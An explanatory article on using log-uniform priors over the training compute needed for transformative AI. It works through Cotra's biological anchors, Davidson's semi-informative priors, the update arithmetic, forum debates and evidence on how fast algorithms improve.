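# Log-uniform priors over the training compute required for transformative AI

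## Background: how compute is used to forecast transformative AI

A log-uniform prior over training compute is a simple starting point for forecasting when transformative artificial intelligence might arrive. The forecaster chooses a lowest and a highest plausible value for the computation needed to train such a system, then gives every power of ten between them the same probability. The bounds usually come from rough estimates of the computation in brains and in evolution, and they are about twenty powers of ten apart. This is the simplest of several compute-based forecasting methods. The best known of the others came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, in 2020 and 2021.

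### The basic terms

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. A system that could do the hardest parts of science and engineering might qualify, but a program that answers customer-service calls would fall well short. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) quantified the effect as an increase in world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Open Philanthropy chose the term for its own planning. Holden Karnofsky described it in 2016, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, as more inclusive than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". Luke Muehlhauser later acknowledged, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

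That definition describes the AI's effects but not what it is like inside, which makes transformative AI hard to forecast directly. Cotra therefore used a proxy, the amount of computation needed to train a single model that would bring about the transition if many copies of it were at work everywhere. She described this proxy in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP.

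Forecasters measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one AI system, excluding the computation used to run it afterwards. The largest known training run as of September 2020 was for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost around $4.6 million, according to Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*.

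Numbers this large are easier to work with using their exponents. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a $3 coffee and a $3,000 second-hand car are three OOMs apart in price. The distance to the Sun is roughly twenty OOMs greater than the width of an atom.

The last term is the prior, a probability distribution held before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Davidson introduces it with a puzzle from the mathematician Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know about the universe is that it has risen every day so far. Laplace's prior treated every possible chance of a sunrise as equally likely, and he then updated it on the sunrises observed. After three sunrises, his rule gives a probability of 4/5 for a fourth.

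Laplace's rule of succession gives odd results for AI. Suppose each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where the field is usually said to have begun, counts as one attempt at artificial general intelligence (AGI). The people at the workshop should then have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, as the research organisation Epoch AI points out in its explainer *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022). Laplace's uniform prior looks neutral, but here it is a very strong and rather implausible assumption. The conclusions could also change considerably if attempts were counted in days instead of years.

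### Requirement and availability

One of the two parts of a compute-based forecast is a probability distribution over the compute requirement, C, which is the training compute that would suffice for TAI. C depends on the algorithms available, since better algorithms need less compute to get the same result. Most forecasts of this kind define C relative to the algorithms of 2020. The post *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* turns this into a question for sceptics. If researchers had a trillion times more compute but only the algorithms and ideas of 2020, how likely is it that they could build some form of TAI? Someone who answers "very likely" assigns most of their probability to values of C less than twelve OOMs above the compute used in that year's training runs.

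The other half of the forecast is a projection of the compute available each year, which is the FLOP a dollar buys multiplied by the dollars somebody is willing to spend on one training run. Cotra assumed about 10^17 FLOP per dollar for a well-optimised run in 2020, a figure she called optimistic. At that price, a billion dollars buys 10^26 FLOP. The projection rises over time as hardware gets cheaper and budgets grow.

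The probability that TAI is affordable by a given year is the probability that C is at or below the compute available in that year. For example, if a forecaster assigns a 30% probability to C being at or below 10^30 FLOP, and projected compute reaches 10^30 FLOP in 2040, the forecast probability that TAI is affordable by 2040 is 30%.

Algorithmic progress reduces the training compute required over time. If 2030 methods need a tenth of the compute that 2020 methods needed, a training run of 10^28 FLOP in 2030 achieves as much as one of 10^29 FLOP in 2020. Forecasters can account for this in two equivalent ways. They can lower the requirement each year, or they can hold it fixed and count effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year.

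According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, the availability half of Cotra's draft assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that algorithmic progress would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. The resulting median date was 2052. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, no longer considers a timeline centred on the 2050s plausible and places the current discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. A passage from it, quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, attributes the miss to algorithmic progress, which ran at 200% a year, far above the forecast. The projections of spending and hardware prices were close. The error was therefore mainly in the forecast growth of effective compute, which leaves open whether the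 distribution over C was any good.

Even a perfect forecast of this kind gives only the date when enough compute becomes affordable. TAI could come later if researchers lack the data or training environments, or if a government intervenes. It could also come earlier if there is a cheaper way to develop it than training a single model.

### Cotra's six hypotheses

Most of Cotra's report concerns the training compute requirement. She looked for biological quantities that might indicate how much computation it takes to produce intelligence, built a distribution around each, and mixed the distributions.

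Three of the hypotheses start from the compute the human brain uses to run. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run on about 10^16 FLOP/s, one OOM above her central estimate for the brain. She inferred from the proportions of existing neural networks that such a model would have some 3 × 10^14 parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. An empirical scaling law then gives the number of training examples required for that many parameters. The length of each example depends on what she called the effective horizon length, which is how much experience the model must go through before it is possible to tell whether a change to it was an improvement. Guessing the next word of a text gives feedback almost at once, while learning to master a new profession might give it only after months. The training compute is the product of the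 FLOP/s, the seconds per example and the number of examples.

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into short, medium and long. These three hypotheses and her three others, in ascending order of their medians, are as follows.

- The lifetime anchor ties the requirement to the computation that a child's brain does while growing up, which Cotra multiplied by about a thousand because present systems need far more experience than children do (median about 10^27 FLOP).
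- The short-horizon neural network hypothesis assumes a brain-sized model that learns from examples lasting between a second and about 17 minutes (about 10^31 FLOP).
- The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, some 750 million, and examples that last years (about 3 × 10^33 FLOP).
- The medium-horizon neural network hypothesis stretches the examples to anything up to about a week and a half (about 3 × 10^34 FLOP).
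- The long-horizon neural network hypothesis stretches them further, up to some 32 years, on the ground that natural selection shaped the human ability to learn over whole generations (about 10^38 FLOP).
- The evolution anchor supposes that researchers would have to spend about as much computation as all nervous systems have performed from the first neurons to modern humans (about 10^41 FLOP).

Before combining the six hypotheses' distributions, Cotra cut off their lower ends. The most expensive training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, had used about 10^23 FLOP. If that much were enough for TAI, she argued, some company would already have built it, or would at least have had enormous commercial success with something close to it. She set the probability below 10^23 FLOP to roughly zero and reduced the probability between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions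 at higher values. The lifetime anchor lost about 30% of its probability, and its median rose to 10^28 FLOP. The short-horizon hypothesis lost about 10%, and the others hardly changed. She then weighted the six hypotheses by her own judgment, giving medium horizons the most weight, and reserved about 10% for requirements higher than any of the six would predict.

In *Direct Approach*, Epoch AI describes the resulting distribution as spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude. It objects that the underlying model has many free variables and that its forecasts are hard to test, since models of this type predict human-level AI but no earlier milestones. The objection has some force, because a reader who disagrees with, for example, the weight on long horizons has little to go on except a different intuition.

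### Where the even spread comes in

The six hypotheses and their subjective weights produce a distribution that covers twenty-odd orders of magnitude of training compute. Because the result is so wide, a forecaster could skip the hypotheses and weights and spread the probability evenly across those orders of magnitude. Davidson's report includes a worked version of this shortcut.

Davidson defines AGI as one or more programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. He asks what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they know little more than how much time, labour and compute the field has used without success. His main framework is a corrected version of Laplace's rule, in which the forecaster sets the chance of success on the first attempt by looking at other ambitious technologies. In the part where attempts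 are increases in compute, he also describes "an interesting alternative approach". The forecaster assumes that AGI is unlikely before developers can afford to run a brain-sized system for two weeks, long enough to find the bugs in it (about 10^21 FLOP), and very likely once they can afford as much computation as evolution used (about 10^41 FLOP), then spreads the probability log-uniformly between those points.

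Davidson gave this model the same weight as each of three others in his compute estimate. He thought it more appropriate than his own framework for anyone confident that the amount of computation evolution used would be enough, because his framework of repeated trials with an unknown chance of success has no natural place for an end-point.

In forum discussions between 2020 and 2022, people used log-uniform priors for quick estimates, often to check Cotra's more elaborate one. One commenter treated the evolution figure as a loose upper bound and divided 85% of the total probability equally among the roughly eighteen orders of magnitude between the compute of the day and that bound, which gave each close to 5%. The commenter then wondered why Cotra had given the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, when the naive calculation would put about 25% on the same region.

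Cotra's own distribution is not log-uniform, although it is so broad that 5% per order of magnitude is a passable summary of it. She used log-uniform distributions for one input, the horizon length, within each of the short, medium and long categories and again for the genome anchor. Her uncertainty about model size and the scaling law then smooths the edges of these distributions, and the final mixture has more probability in the middle of the range, where four of the six medians fall between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, than towards either end. She also gave a reason for each hypothesis, whereas someone who uses a log-uniform prior needs reasons only for the two bounds and claims to know nothing about what lies between them.

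An even spread over OOMs may be a fair expression of ignorance, or it may build in the answer. A forecaster who cannot tell whether C has 25 digits or 40 seems to need a special reason to favour one exponent over another. But someone had to choose the bounds, and to spread probability evenly over the exponent of training compute rather than, for instance, the number of years until TAI. Laplace's rule also looked impartial until someone worked out what it implied for 1956. If the bounds are twenty OOMs apart, each OOM gets 5%, and the forecast for any year follows from how far available compute has risen between the bounds.

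## What a log-uniform distribution is and how to calculate with it

A log-uniform prior treats the logarithm of the compute requirement C as equally likely to fall anywhere between two limits. In base ten, this logarithm is the exponent when C is written as a power of ten. Davidson's bounds of 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP make the formulas easy to work through because they are 20 orders of magnitude apart.

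### Density, median and mean

Call the lower bound L and the upper bound U. The OOM from 10^22 to 10^23 is ten times as wide, counted in FLOP, as the OOM from 10^21 to 10^22. If both are to hold the same probability, the probability per FLOP must be a tenth as high in the wider one. Applied across the whole range, this means that the probability density falls in inverse proportion to C:

p(C) = 1 / (C ln(U/L)), for C between L and U, and zero elsewhere.

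Here ln is the natural logarithm, and dividing by ln(U/L) makes the total probability equal 1. For Davidson's bounds, ln(U/L) is ln(10^20), or about 46.05. Integrating the density over one OOM, from C to 10C, gives ln 10 / ln(U/L), which is 2.303/46.05, or 5%. C cancels out, so the result is the same wherever the OOM starts.

Statisticians also call the log-uniform distribution the reciprocal distribution, and astronomers and physicists often call it the Jeffreys prior. *On the shape of the mass-function of dense clumps* (2013), a paper on clouds of interstellar gas, gives the same formula for the Jeffreys prior and describes it as assigning equal probability per decade, meaning per factor of ten.

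The cumulative probability, meaning the chance that C is no greater than some amount x, is

P(C ≤ x) = log(x/L) / log(U/L).

The logarithm can use any base, since the base cancels. In base ten, the formula divides the number of OOMs between L and x by the number between L and U. The probability that 10^26 FLOP would suffice is therefore 5/20, or 25%. On a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, the cumulative probability is a straight line from 0% at L to 100% at U.

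The median is √(LU), the geometric mean of the bounds. Its exponent is halfway between those of the bounds, so here the median is 10^31 FLOP. The mean is (U − L)/ln(U/L), which comes to about 2 × 10^39 FLOP, more than eight OOMs above the median. C has only an 8% chance of exceeding the mean. The mean is so high because the top OOM contributes 90% of it, despite holding only 5% of the probability.

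Changing the bounds also affects the median and the mean very differently. Raising U by one OOM raises the median by half an OOM but multiplies the mean by 9.5. Lowering L by one OOM lowers the median by half an OOM but the mean by only about 5%. The "expected compute requirement" therefore mostly reflects the upper bound, and a forecaster will learn more from the median or the cumulative probability.

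A log-uniform distribution needs both a lower and an upper bound. *Inferring the intensity of Poisson processes*, which concerns the search for bursts of gravitational waves, shows why the lower bound is necessary. There are infinitely many OOMs between zero and any positive burst rate, and a log-uniform prior gives each the same weight. Unless the physicists cut the prior off somewhere above zero, the low rates dominate even after they take their data into account. Removing the upper bound on C causes the same problem, because spreading probability evenly over infinitely many OOMs leaves each with none.

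### The contrast with a prior uniform in C

"Uniform prior" could also mean a prior that is uniform over C itself, which gives every interval of the same width, such as 10^30 FLOP, the same probability. The range from 10^40 to 10^41 FLOP contains 90% of the values between the bounds, so this prior puts 90% of its probability in the top OOM. The next OOM down gets 9%, and the other eighteen together get 1%. The chance that 10^31 FLOP would be enough is about one in ten billion, compared with 50% under the log-uniform prior. *Bayesian analysis of exoplanet and binary orbits* (2012) gives this tilt towards the higher OOMs as the reason a uniform prior is unsuitable for a quantity that may span several of them.

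Data do not always correct the uniform prior's tilt toward large values. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, asked what life's early appearance on Earth implies about how readily it arises on similar planets. In one calculation, their log-uniform prior ran from 0.001 to 1,000 origins of life per billion years, and their uniform prior from zero to 1,000. Before any evidence, the log-uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the rate is below one per billion years, while the uniform prior gives 0.1%. Under fairly optimistic assumptions about the dates, the evidence cut the log-uniform figure to about 12% but had almost no effect on the uniform one. Anyone who started from the uniform prior would have concluded that life arises easily, almost entirely because of the prior.

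### Reserving a tail above the upper bound

So far, all the probability lies between L and U. But TAI might need more compute than U, or no amount of training compute might be enough. A forecaster can allow for this by spreading only a probability of w between the bounds and reserving the remaining 1 − w for these two cases. If there are n OOMs between the bounds, each OOM gets probability w/n.

Davidson reserves 20% for requirements above the amount of computation that evolution used, so w is 0.8 and each of his twenty OOMs gets 4% instead of 5%. The cumulative probability shrinks in the same proportion, so the chance that 10^26 FLOP would suffice falls from 25% to 20%, and the line on the chart reaches only 80% at U.

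The tail also raises the median. At 4% per OOM, it takes 12.5 OOMs to accumulate 50%, so the median is 10^33.5 FLOP, about 300 times higher than before. If the forecaster reserved more than half the probability, the median would lie above U, and its value could not be calculated from the model. The mean cannot be calculated for any w below 1, because the forecaster has not specified how far above U the reserved probability extends. This does not affect a forecast covering years in which available compute stays below U, which depends only on the size of the tail.

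### Updating on the OOMs already passed

Suppose training compute has risen k OOMs above L and nobody has built TAI. For the algebra, this means only that C is not in any of those k OOMs. They held a probability of wk/n between them, so 1 − wk/n remains. Dividing everything that remains by this total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again, and each OOM still ahead now carries

(w/n) / (1 − wk/n).

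For example, if w = 0.8, n = 20 and k = 5, the five eliminated OOMs held 20% of the probability, which leaves 80%. Dividing by 0.8 raises each remaining OOM from 4% to 5% and the reserved tail from 20% to 25%. The same method works for fractions of an OOM. After 2.5 OOMs are eliminated, each remaining one holds about 4.4%.

The remaining OOMs are still equally likely to contain C, so the chance of reaching C within the next m of them is m times the chance for one. If compute is about to rise by three OOMs from k = 5, the chance is 3 × 5% = 15%. A forecaster who took the three OOMs one at a time, updating after each failure, would get the same total.

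With no tail (w = 1), the formula simplifies to 1/(n − k), where n − k is the number of OOMs between current compute and U. Suppose current compute is 10^26 FLOP and U is 10^41. Compute has passed five of twenty OOMs if L is 10^21, and two of seventeen if L is 10^24. In both cases fifteen OOMs remain, and each has a probability of 1/15, or 6.7%. People who chose different lower bounds therefore make the same forecast once compute has passed both.

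With a reserved tail, L still has a slight effect. If both forecasters started with 20% above U, the one with the lower L now assigns 5.0% to the next OOM and the other assigns 5.2%. The tail's share of the probability grows a little with every OOM that passes, and more OOMs have passed for the forecaster who started lower. The difference disappears if they set the size of the tail as of today instead of at the outset.

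This arithmetic is easier if you treat the probability that the search fails as extra places you can't search. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) consider a person looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. The other 20% is equivalent to two more drawers that are locked. After the person finds i drawers empty, 10 − i remain, including the locked ones, so the next drawer has a 1/(10 − i) chance of holding the letter. The chance that the letter is in any of the remaining unlocked drawers is (8 − i)/(10 − i). Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* derives this formula in the same way.

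For C, each drawer is one OOM. Davidson puts 4% on each of twenty OOMs, so his 20% tail is equivalent to five locked drawers, for a total of twenty-five. After k OOMs without TAI, the probability that TAI arrives in the next one is 1/(25 − k), and the probability that C is at or below U is (20 − k)/(25 − k). For other values of w and n, the starting number of drawers is n/w.

*hope function*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests applying the desk problem to someone who checks every year whether anyone has created AI. With a log-uniform prior over compute, each drawer should represent a tenfold increase in training compute rather than a year, so someone who checks after a year without any growth in compute has not opened another drawer.

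### Why the chance rises towards the upper bound

As compute increases without producing TAI, the probability of success in the next OOM rises and the probability that C is below U falls.

| OOMs passed (k) | Chance in the next OOM, no tail | Chance in the next OOM, 20% tail | Chance that C is at or below U, 20% tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4% | 80% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 5% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 6.7% | 67% |
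| 15 | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 19 | 100% | 17% | 17% |

Many people find this combination hard to see. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students two search or waiting problems each, one about the chance of success at the next step and the other about the chance of success overall. Only 12 answered that the first chance rises and the second falls, and nobody who was asked for numbers got them all right. In most answers, a probability that should have changed stayed constant. Some students kept the chance that the letter was in the desk at 80% however many drawers were empty, and others kept the chance for each unopened drawer at 10%. When the researchers added the two locked drawers to the picture, 18 of 54 students gave correct figures.

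A forecaster can make the same mistakes about C. If they leave each OOM at 4% after ten failures, they understate the chance for the next one, which should be 6.7%. If they instead keep the total below U at 80% and divide it among the ten remaining OOMs, they get 8% for each, which is too high.

The conditional probability of success rises because the distribution has an end-point. Every OOM has the same unconditional probability, w/n. The conditional probability, given failure so far, is w/n divided by the remaining probability, which shrinks with each OOM passed. Without a tail, only w/n remains by the last OOM, so success there is certain. Falk and colleagues illustrate this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which the detective is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. As busts are smashed without revealing it, the chance that the next one contains it rises from one in six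 to certainty. Reserving 20% for a tail keeps the conditional probability below certainty, because the remaining probability never falls below 20% within the range. In the last OOM, the chance of success is 4/(4 + 20), or about 17%.

Davidson's main framework of repeated trials behaves in the opposite way. Each failure is evidence that the unknown chance of success is low, so the next trial looks less likely to succeed than the last. Under a log-uniform prior, a failure only rules out the OOM that was tried as the location of C, and doesn't make the OOMs ahead look less likely.

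Davidson shows the effect with an example in which AGI is impossible below 10^20 FLOP and 90% likely by 10^40, and each order of magnitude counts as one trial. His framework gives AGI a more than 50% chance by 10^23 FLOP and a more than 75% chance by 10^29. A log-uniform prior that spreads the same 90% between the same bounds gives 13.5% by 10^23 FLOP and 40.5% by 10^29.

The gap comes from the conditional chances, meaning the chance that each OOM is enough if the earlier ones were not. With Davidson's usual setting for how quickly failures lower the estimate, his framework gives the first OOM a 31% chance, falling to 4.5% by the twentieth. The log-uniform prior has the same twenty percentages in reverse order, rising from 4.5% to 31%, so both models reach 90% at 10^40 FLOP. Davidson's framework puts most of that probability close to the start.

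## The rule of thumb: between two bounds, guess the middle exponent

These formulas work for any quantity that a forecaster spreads evenly over OOMs, so they don't justify treating the compute requirement that way. A commenter on Holden Karnofsky's 2021 post *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* gave the most direct defence of doing so. The commenter thought that if 10^43 FLOP would be enough to achieve something and 10^23 FLOP would not, with everything else held constant, this alone was reason to guess a 50% chance that 10^33 FLOP would be enough.

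### From an upper bound to 5% per OOM

Karnofsky was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had argued that estimates taken from biology have no useful connection with how people will build AGI. Karnofsky treats the estimates as a soft upper bound, because by the time developers can afford one known route to TAI, somebody will plausibly have used it or found a cheaper one. Yudkowsky objected that the compute a method requires is an upper bound only if the method works, and he doubted that a scaled-up GPT-3 would improve much on GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something close to that architecture, with decades of further innovation, probably would work. The objection is weaker against the estimate of the compute needed to rerun evolution, because evolution has already produced human intelligence.

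The commenters put that requirement at about 10^43 operations, two OOMs above Cotra's median. One of them calculated that solar-powered computers surrounding a star would take roughly a year to perform that many. Nobody expects to have that much compute soon, so readers may fairly ask how the figure is relevant to a forecast for this century.

Another commenter answered with a thought experiment in which every country bans AI experiments using more than ten times the compute of today's largest system, and then someone proves that a hundred times would be enough for human-level AI. The proof should make us expect human-level AI sooner, even though the ban means nobody will ever use that much compute, because ten times might also be enough, or might become enough after another decade of research.

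A critic in the same thread replied that the example depends on its small numbers. Programmers can often make an algorithm or its implementation ten times faster, but could almost never make it 10^10 times faster that way. Speedups of that size usually come from a different class of algorithm, and the number of operations it needs has no particular connection with the number the old one needed. On this view, learning that brute-force evolution takes 10^43 operations is no better a guide to whether another method could work with 10^30 than learning that it takes 10^70.

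The critic then asked what would change if the figure for evolution were 10^60. The defender of the rule replied that about forty OOMs would lie below the bound instead of twenty, so a typical OOM would get about 2.5% of the probability instead of 5%. The critic asked whether anyone would accept this as a general principle: if a known method needs Y times more computation than you have, there is a 50% chance that a related method needs only √Y times more. The defender broadly accepted it.

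The even spread also gives a 20% chance of AGI within the next four OOMs. The critic thought this far too high, since brute-force evolution can't achieve much with so little compute. But the defender meant the 20% to cover AGI by any method, rather than by a scaled-down version of evolution, for someone who takes only this consideration into account. The defender added that nobody would do that, but still considered 20% better than most communities' estimates.

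### Whether one method's cost is evidence about another's

C is the compute needed by the most efficient method that works, so a known method such as evolution sets a ceiling on it. The two sides disagree about whether moving that ceiling should change the probabilities below it. Suppose a forecaster has studied neural networks and gives them a 30% chance of producing AGI with 10^30 FLOP or less. If the compute evolution used has no bearing on the compute needed to train neural networks, raising the estimate for evolution from 10^43 to 10^60 FLOP should not change the 30%. Under a log-uniform prior that runs from 10^23 FLOP to the evolution estimate, the same revision would cut the probability that 10^30 FLOP is enough from 35% to 19%.

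That cut is reasonable only if the compute one method needs is evidence about how much another needs. The defender thought it often is, even when the methods are very different. A known algorithm, even a very slow one, also suggests that the problem can be solved at all. The critic pointed out that neural networks might stop improving at some size and never reach AGI, wherever the bound from evolution is.

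The critic seems right about a forecaster who already has a worked-out view of neural networks, because the bound then only removes whatever probability lay above it. The rule is more useful to someone with no such view, and the defender proposed it for that case. The critic also challenged the rule by asking whether it applied to the energy density of fuel for interstellar travel. The defender replied that a log-uniform guess is reasonable for any number known only to lie between two bounds of this sort of size, including the mass of a random object in the universe.

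However, the defender's other examples are a problem for the rule. They include the best result achievable with a particular method and the best achievable with any method discovered over the next hundred years. If the bounds are 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP in both cases, the rule gives both a median of 10^33 FLOP. But if the particular method is already known, the second compute requirement can't be higher than the first, and a century of research should make it lower. The forecaster has to decide which requirement C refers to before choosing the bounds.

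Defining C as the compute required with 2020 algorithms avoids double counting. If a forecaster assigns probability to low values of C because someone may discover better algorithms, and then also adds algorithmic progress to effective compute, they count the same discoveries twice.

### Very wide ranges

The defender made an exception for much wider ranges. If 2^(2^100) FLOP would be enough and 2^(2^10) would not, the middle exponent is about 2^99, which makes the median 2^(2^99). The defender would rather guess something like 2^(2^50), taking the middle of the exponent's exponent. (The exact middle is 55.)

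This makes only a modest difference for the original range. The midpoint between exponents of 23 and 43 is 33, while the defender's exception gives the geometric mean, √(23 × 43), or about 31.4. The chance of success within the first four orders of magnitude rises from 20% to 26%.

The critic had also compared two jumps in the number of parameters, from 10^11 to 10^16 and from 10^26 to 10^31, and thought the first much more likely to lead to AGI, given failure up to its starting point. The defender disputed the comparison but remarked that an unknown number is generally much more likely to lie in the lower range, just as it is more likely to lie between 11 and 16 than between 26 and 31. A log-uniform prior extending over both ranges would give them equal probability, because each covers five OOMs. The defender's intuition therefore favours low exponents somewhat more than a log-uniform prior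 does, at least when no upper bound is given.

### A bell curve for each method

The commenter who gave about 5% to each of the seventeen or eighteen OOMs below the compute used by evolution faced a different objection. The objector suggested that someone with an estimate of the compute needed for brute-force evolution could instead put a bell curve around it and use the lower OOMs only for competing methods. An evolutionary search with just 10 to 100 agents, the objector argued, surely has a chance of success much closer to zero than to 4%.

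The same critic doubted that a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime would help much if researchers were missing an important idea. The critic compared this to a company trying to build self-replicating nanoscale robots with an atomically precise 3D printer. If nobody at the company has a good idea how to do it, a thousand attempts may not get them far.

The commenter agreed about the bell curve and called the even spread a first pass at a distribution covering all methods. A better approach would be to list the possible methods and draw a bell curve for each, which is roughly what Cotra did. However, the reliability of the result depends on how good the list is. If researchers eventually succeed with a method nobody listed, the curves will have put too little probability in the gaps between them.

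This is a better argument for the even spread than the claim about √Y. It requires only that the forecaster has no idea how much compute the unlisted methods need, not that any one method is equally likely to work at every scale. Someone who trusts part of the list can combine the two approaches, for example by giving 60% to the bell curves and spreading the other 40% evenly.

### What happens to the cost of real algorithms

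The defender also claimed that reductions like the one from 10^40 to 10^30 operations seem routine. This claim was mainly about classical algorithms, such as those for graph problems, with inputs large enough that the slow method needs around 10^40 operations. The defender thought the same was true of machine learning but had much less data on it.

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson tested how common large savings are in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They used textbooks and research papers to trace 113 algorithm families, each made up of the known algorithms for one problem. About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enormously, typically because someone replaced an algorithm whose running time grew exponentially with input size with one whose running time grew much more slowly. Because the savings depended on input size, algorithms improved at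 least as fast as hardware in 30% of families for inputs of a million items, and in 43% for inputs of a billion.

The families cluster around almost no saving and around a very large one, with fewer in between, so an even spread fits them poorly. Still, the first published algorithm for a textbook problem is rarely as crude as rerunning evolution, so the half that barely improved may have had less room to improve.

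Individual problems show how far savings on paper can differ from savings in practice. Linear programming means finding the best plan under linear constraints, such as the cheapest way to run several factories. *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The algorithms therefore saved 4.6 OOMs in fifteen years on a problem of practical size.

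The best-known theoretical advance in linear programming contributed little to this. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method never takes exponentially many steps, which the standard simplex method can do in the worst case. But the simplex method is usually much faster on real problems.

Factoring large numbers is a better case for the critic. In 2020, Fabrice Boudot, Pierrick Gaudry, Aurore Guillevic and colleagues factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number. Trying every possible divisor would have taken about 10^125 divisions. Pollard's rho method, published in 1975, needs roughly the square root of that, or 10^62 steps, which is almost exactly what the √Y principle predicts. The team used a different class of algorithm, the number field sieve, and needed about 2,700 core-years, or some 2 × 10^20 processor cycles. The saving over trying every divisor was more than a hundred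 OOMs, on a number small enough to factor in practice.

Someone who knew only how many steps trial division takes, and that reading the number takes about 10^3 steps, would have guessed 10^64 by taking the middle exponent. The geometric mean of the two exponents gives about 10^19, which is much closer to the actual number of steps. One well-chosen example proves little, but it fits the defender's exception for very wide ranges.

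Matrix multiplication has a much narrower range. The schoolbook method multiplies two matrices of 10,000 rows and columns with about 10^12 multiplications, and any method must read about 10^8 entries, so the middle exponent is 10. Strassen's method of 1969 reduces the count to about 10^11.2, at most a sixfold reduction. Coppersmith and Winograd's method of 1990 would take about 10^9.5 if you ignore constant factors, but those are so large that the method would save work only on matrices too big for any computer.

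Machine learning is closer to the question, but the measured savings are smaller. Davidson cites an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Over seven years, better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 44, or 1.6 OOMs. At that pace, a saving of ten OOMs would take about 43 years. It would take about 21 years if efficiency tripled each year, the rate reported in the 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast. Many smaller improvements could therefore build up to a factor of 10^10, without the single leap that the critic had in mind.

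Large savings are common enough to justify putting substantial probability far below the amount of compute evolution used. But the evidence does not support a general rule that the median falls at the middle exponent. In these examples, the size of the saving depends heavily on the problem, and nobody knows which example building TAI most resembles.

### Equal progress for each percentage rise in compute

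Davidson has a different reason for counting in OOMs, based on how research turns inputs into progress. He adapts an economic model that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be the level of AI technology and K the compute used in the largest training run so far. The model is

dA/dt = δ × A^φ × dK/dt,

where δ is a constant and φ measures how past progress affects further progress. A positive φ means that earlier advances make new ones easier. A negative φ means that they make new ones harder, perhaps because researchers have already found the easy ideas. In Jones's version, the number of researchers takes the place of dK/dt.

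Davidson assumes φ is below 1. In the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate. If φ were 1 or more, technology should have improved faster and faster.

Dividing both sides by dK/dt gives dA/dK = δA^φ. Integrating this shows that A is proportional to K^(1/(1−φ)) once K is far above its starting value. Each 1% rise in compute therefore improves the technology by about 1/(1−φ)%, however large K already is. The improvement is about 2% if φ is 0.5 and about 0.5% if φ is −1.

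Davidson's second assumption is that each 1% improvement in A has the same unknown chance of leading to AGI. He reasons that successive 1% improvements involve similar qualitative progress, and that nobody knows the necessary improvement even to within a few orders of magnitude. He acknowledges that the assumption is not trivial, since someone could instead assign the same chance to each absolute increase in A. Together, the two assumptions mean that every 1% increase in compute has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

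The model assumes that the largest training run drives progress, a hypothesis that Davidson finds interesting to consider. Ideally, he would measure the total compute used in AI research, but that is harder to do. A commenter in the biological anchors debate raised a more basic doubt, asking why any smooth relationship between compute and performance should persist when researchers switch to a very different kind of algorithm.

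Even if the model is right, it does not produce a log-uniform prior. One OOM contains about 231 successive 1% rises, each with the same chance of success if it takes place. But a later rise can be the first success only if all the earlier ones failed, so it gets less of the initial probability. The estimated chance of success also drops after each failure, which shifts still more probability towards the start.

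Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within twenty OOMs, as in the version of Davidson's model anchored to evolution. With his usual setting for how quickly failures lower the estimate, the probability of AGI within the first k OOMs is k/(k + 20). The table shows the size of each effect by comparing this with a known constant chance and an even spread, both of which also reach 50% after twenty OOMs.

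| Initial probability that AGI arrives in | Log-uniform | Constant, known chance per 1% rise | Constant, unknown chance per 1% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first OOM | 2.5% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| The tenth OOM | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| The twentieth OOM | 2.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| The first ten OOMs | 25% | 29% | 33% |
| The last ten OOMs | 25% | 21% | 17% |

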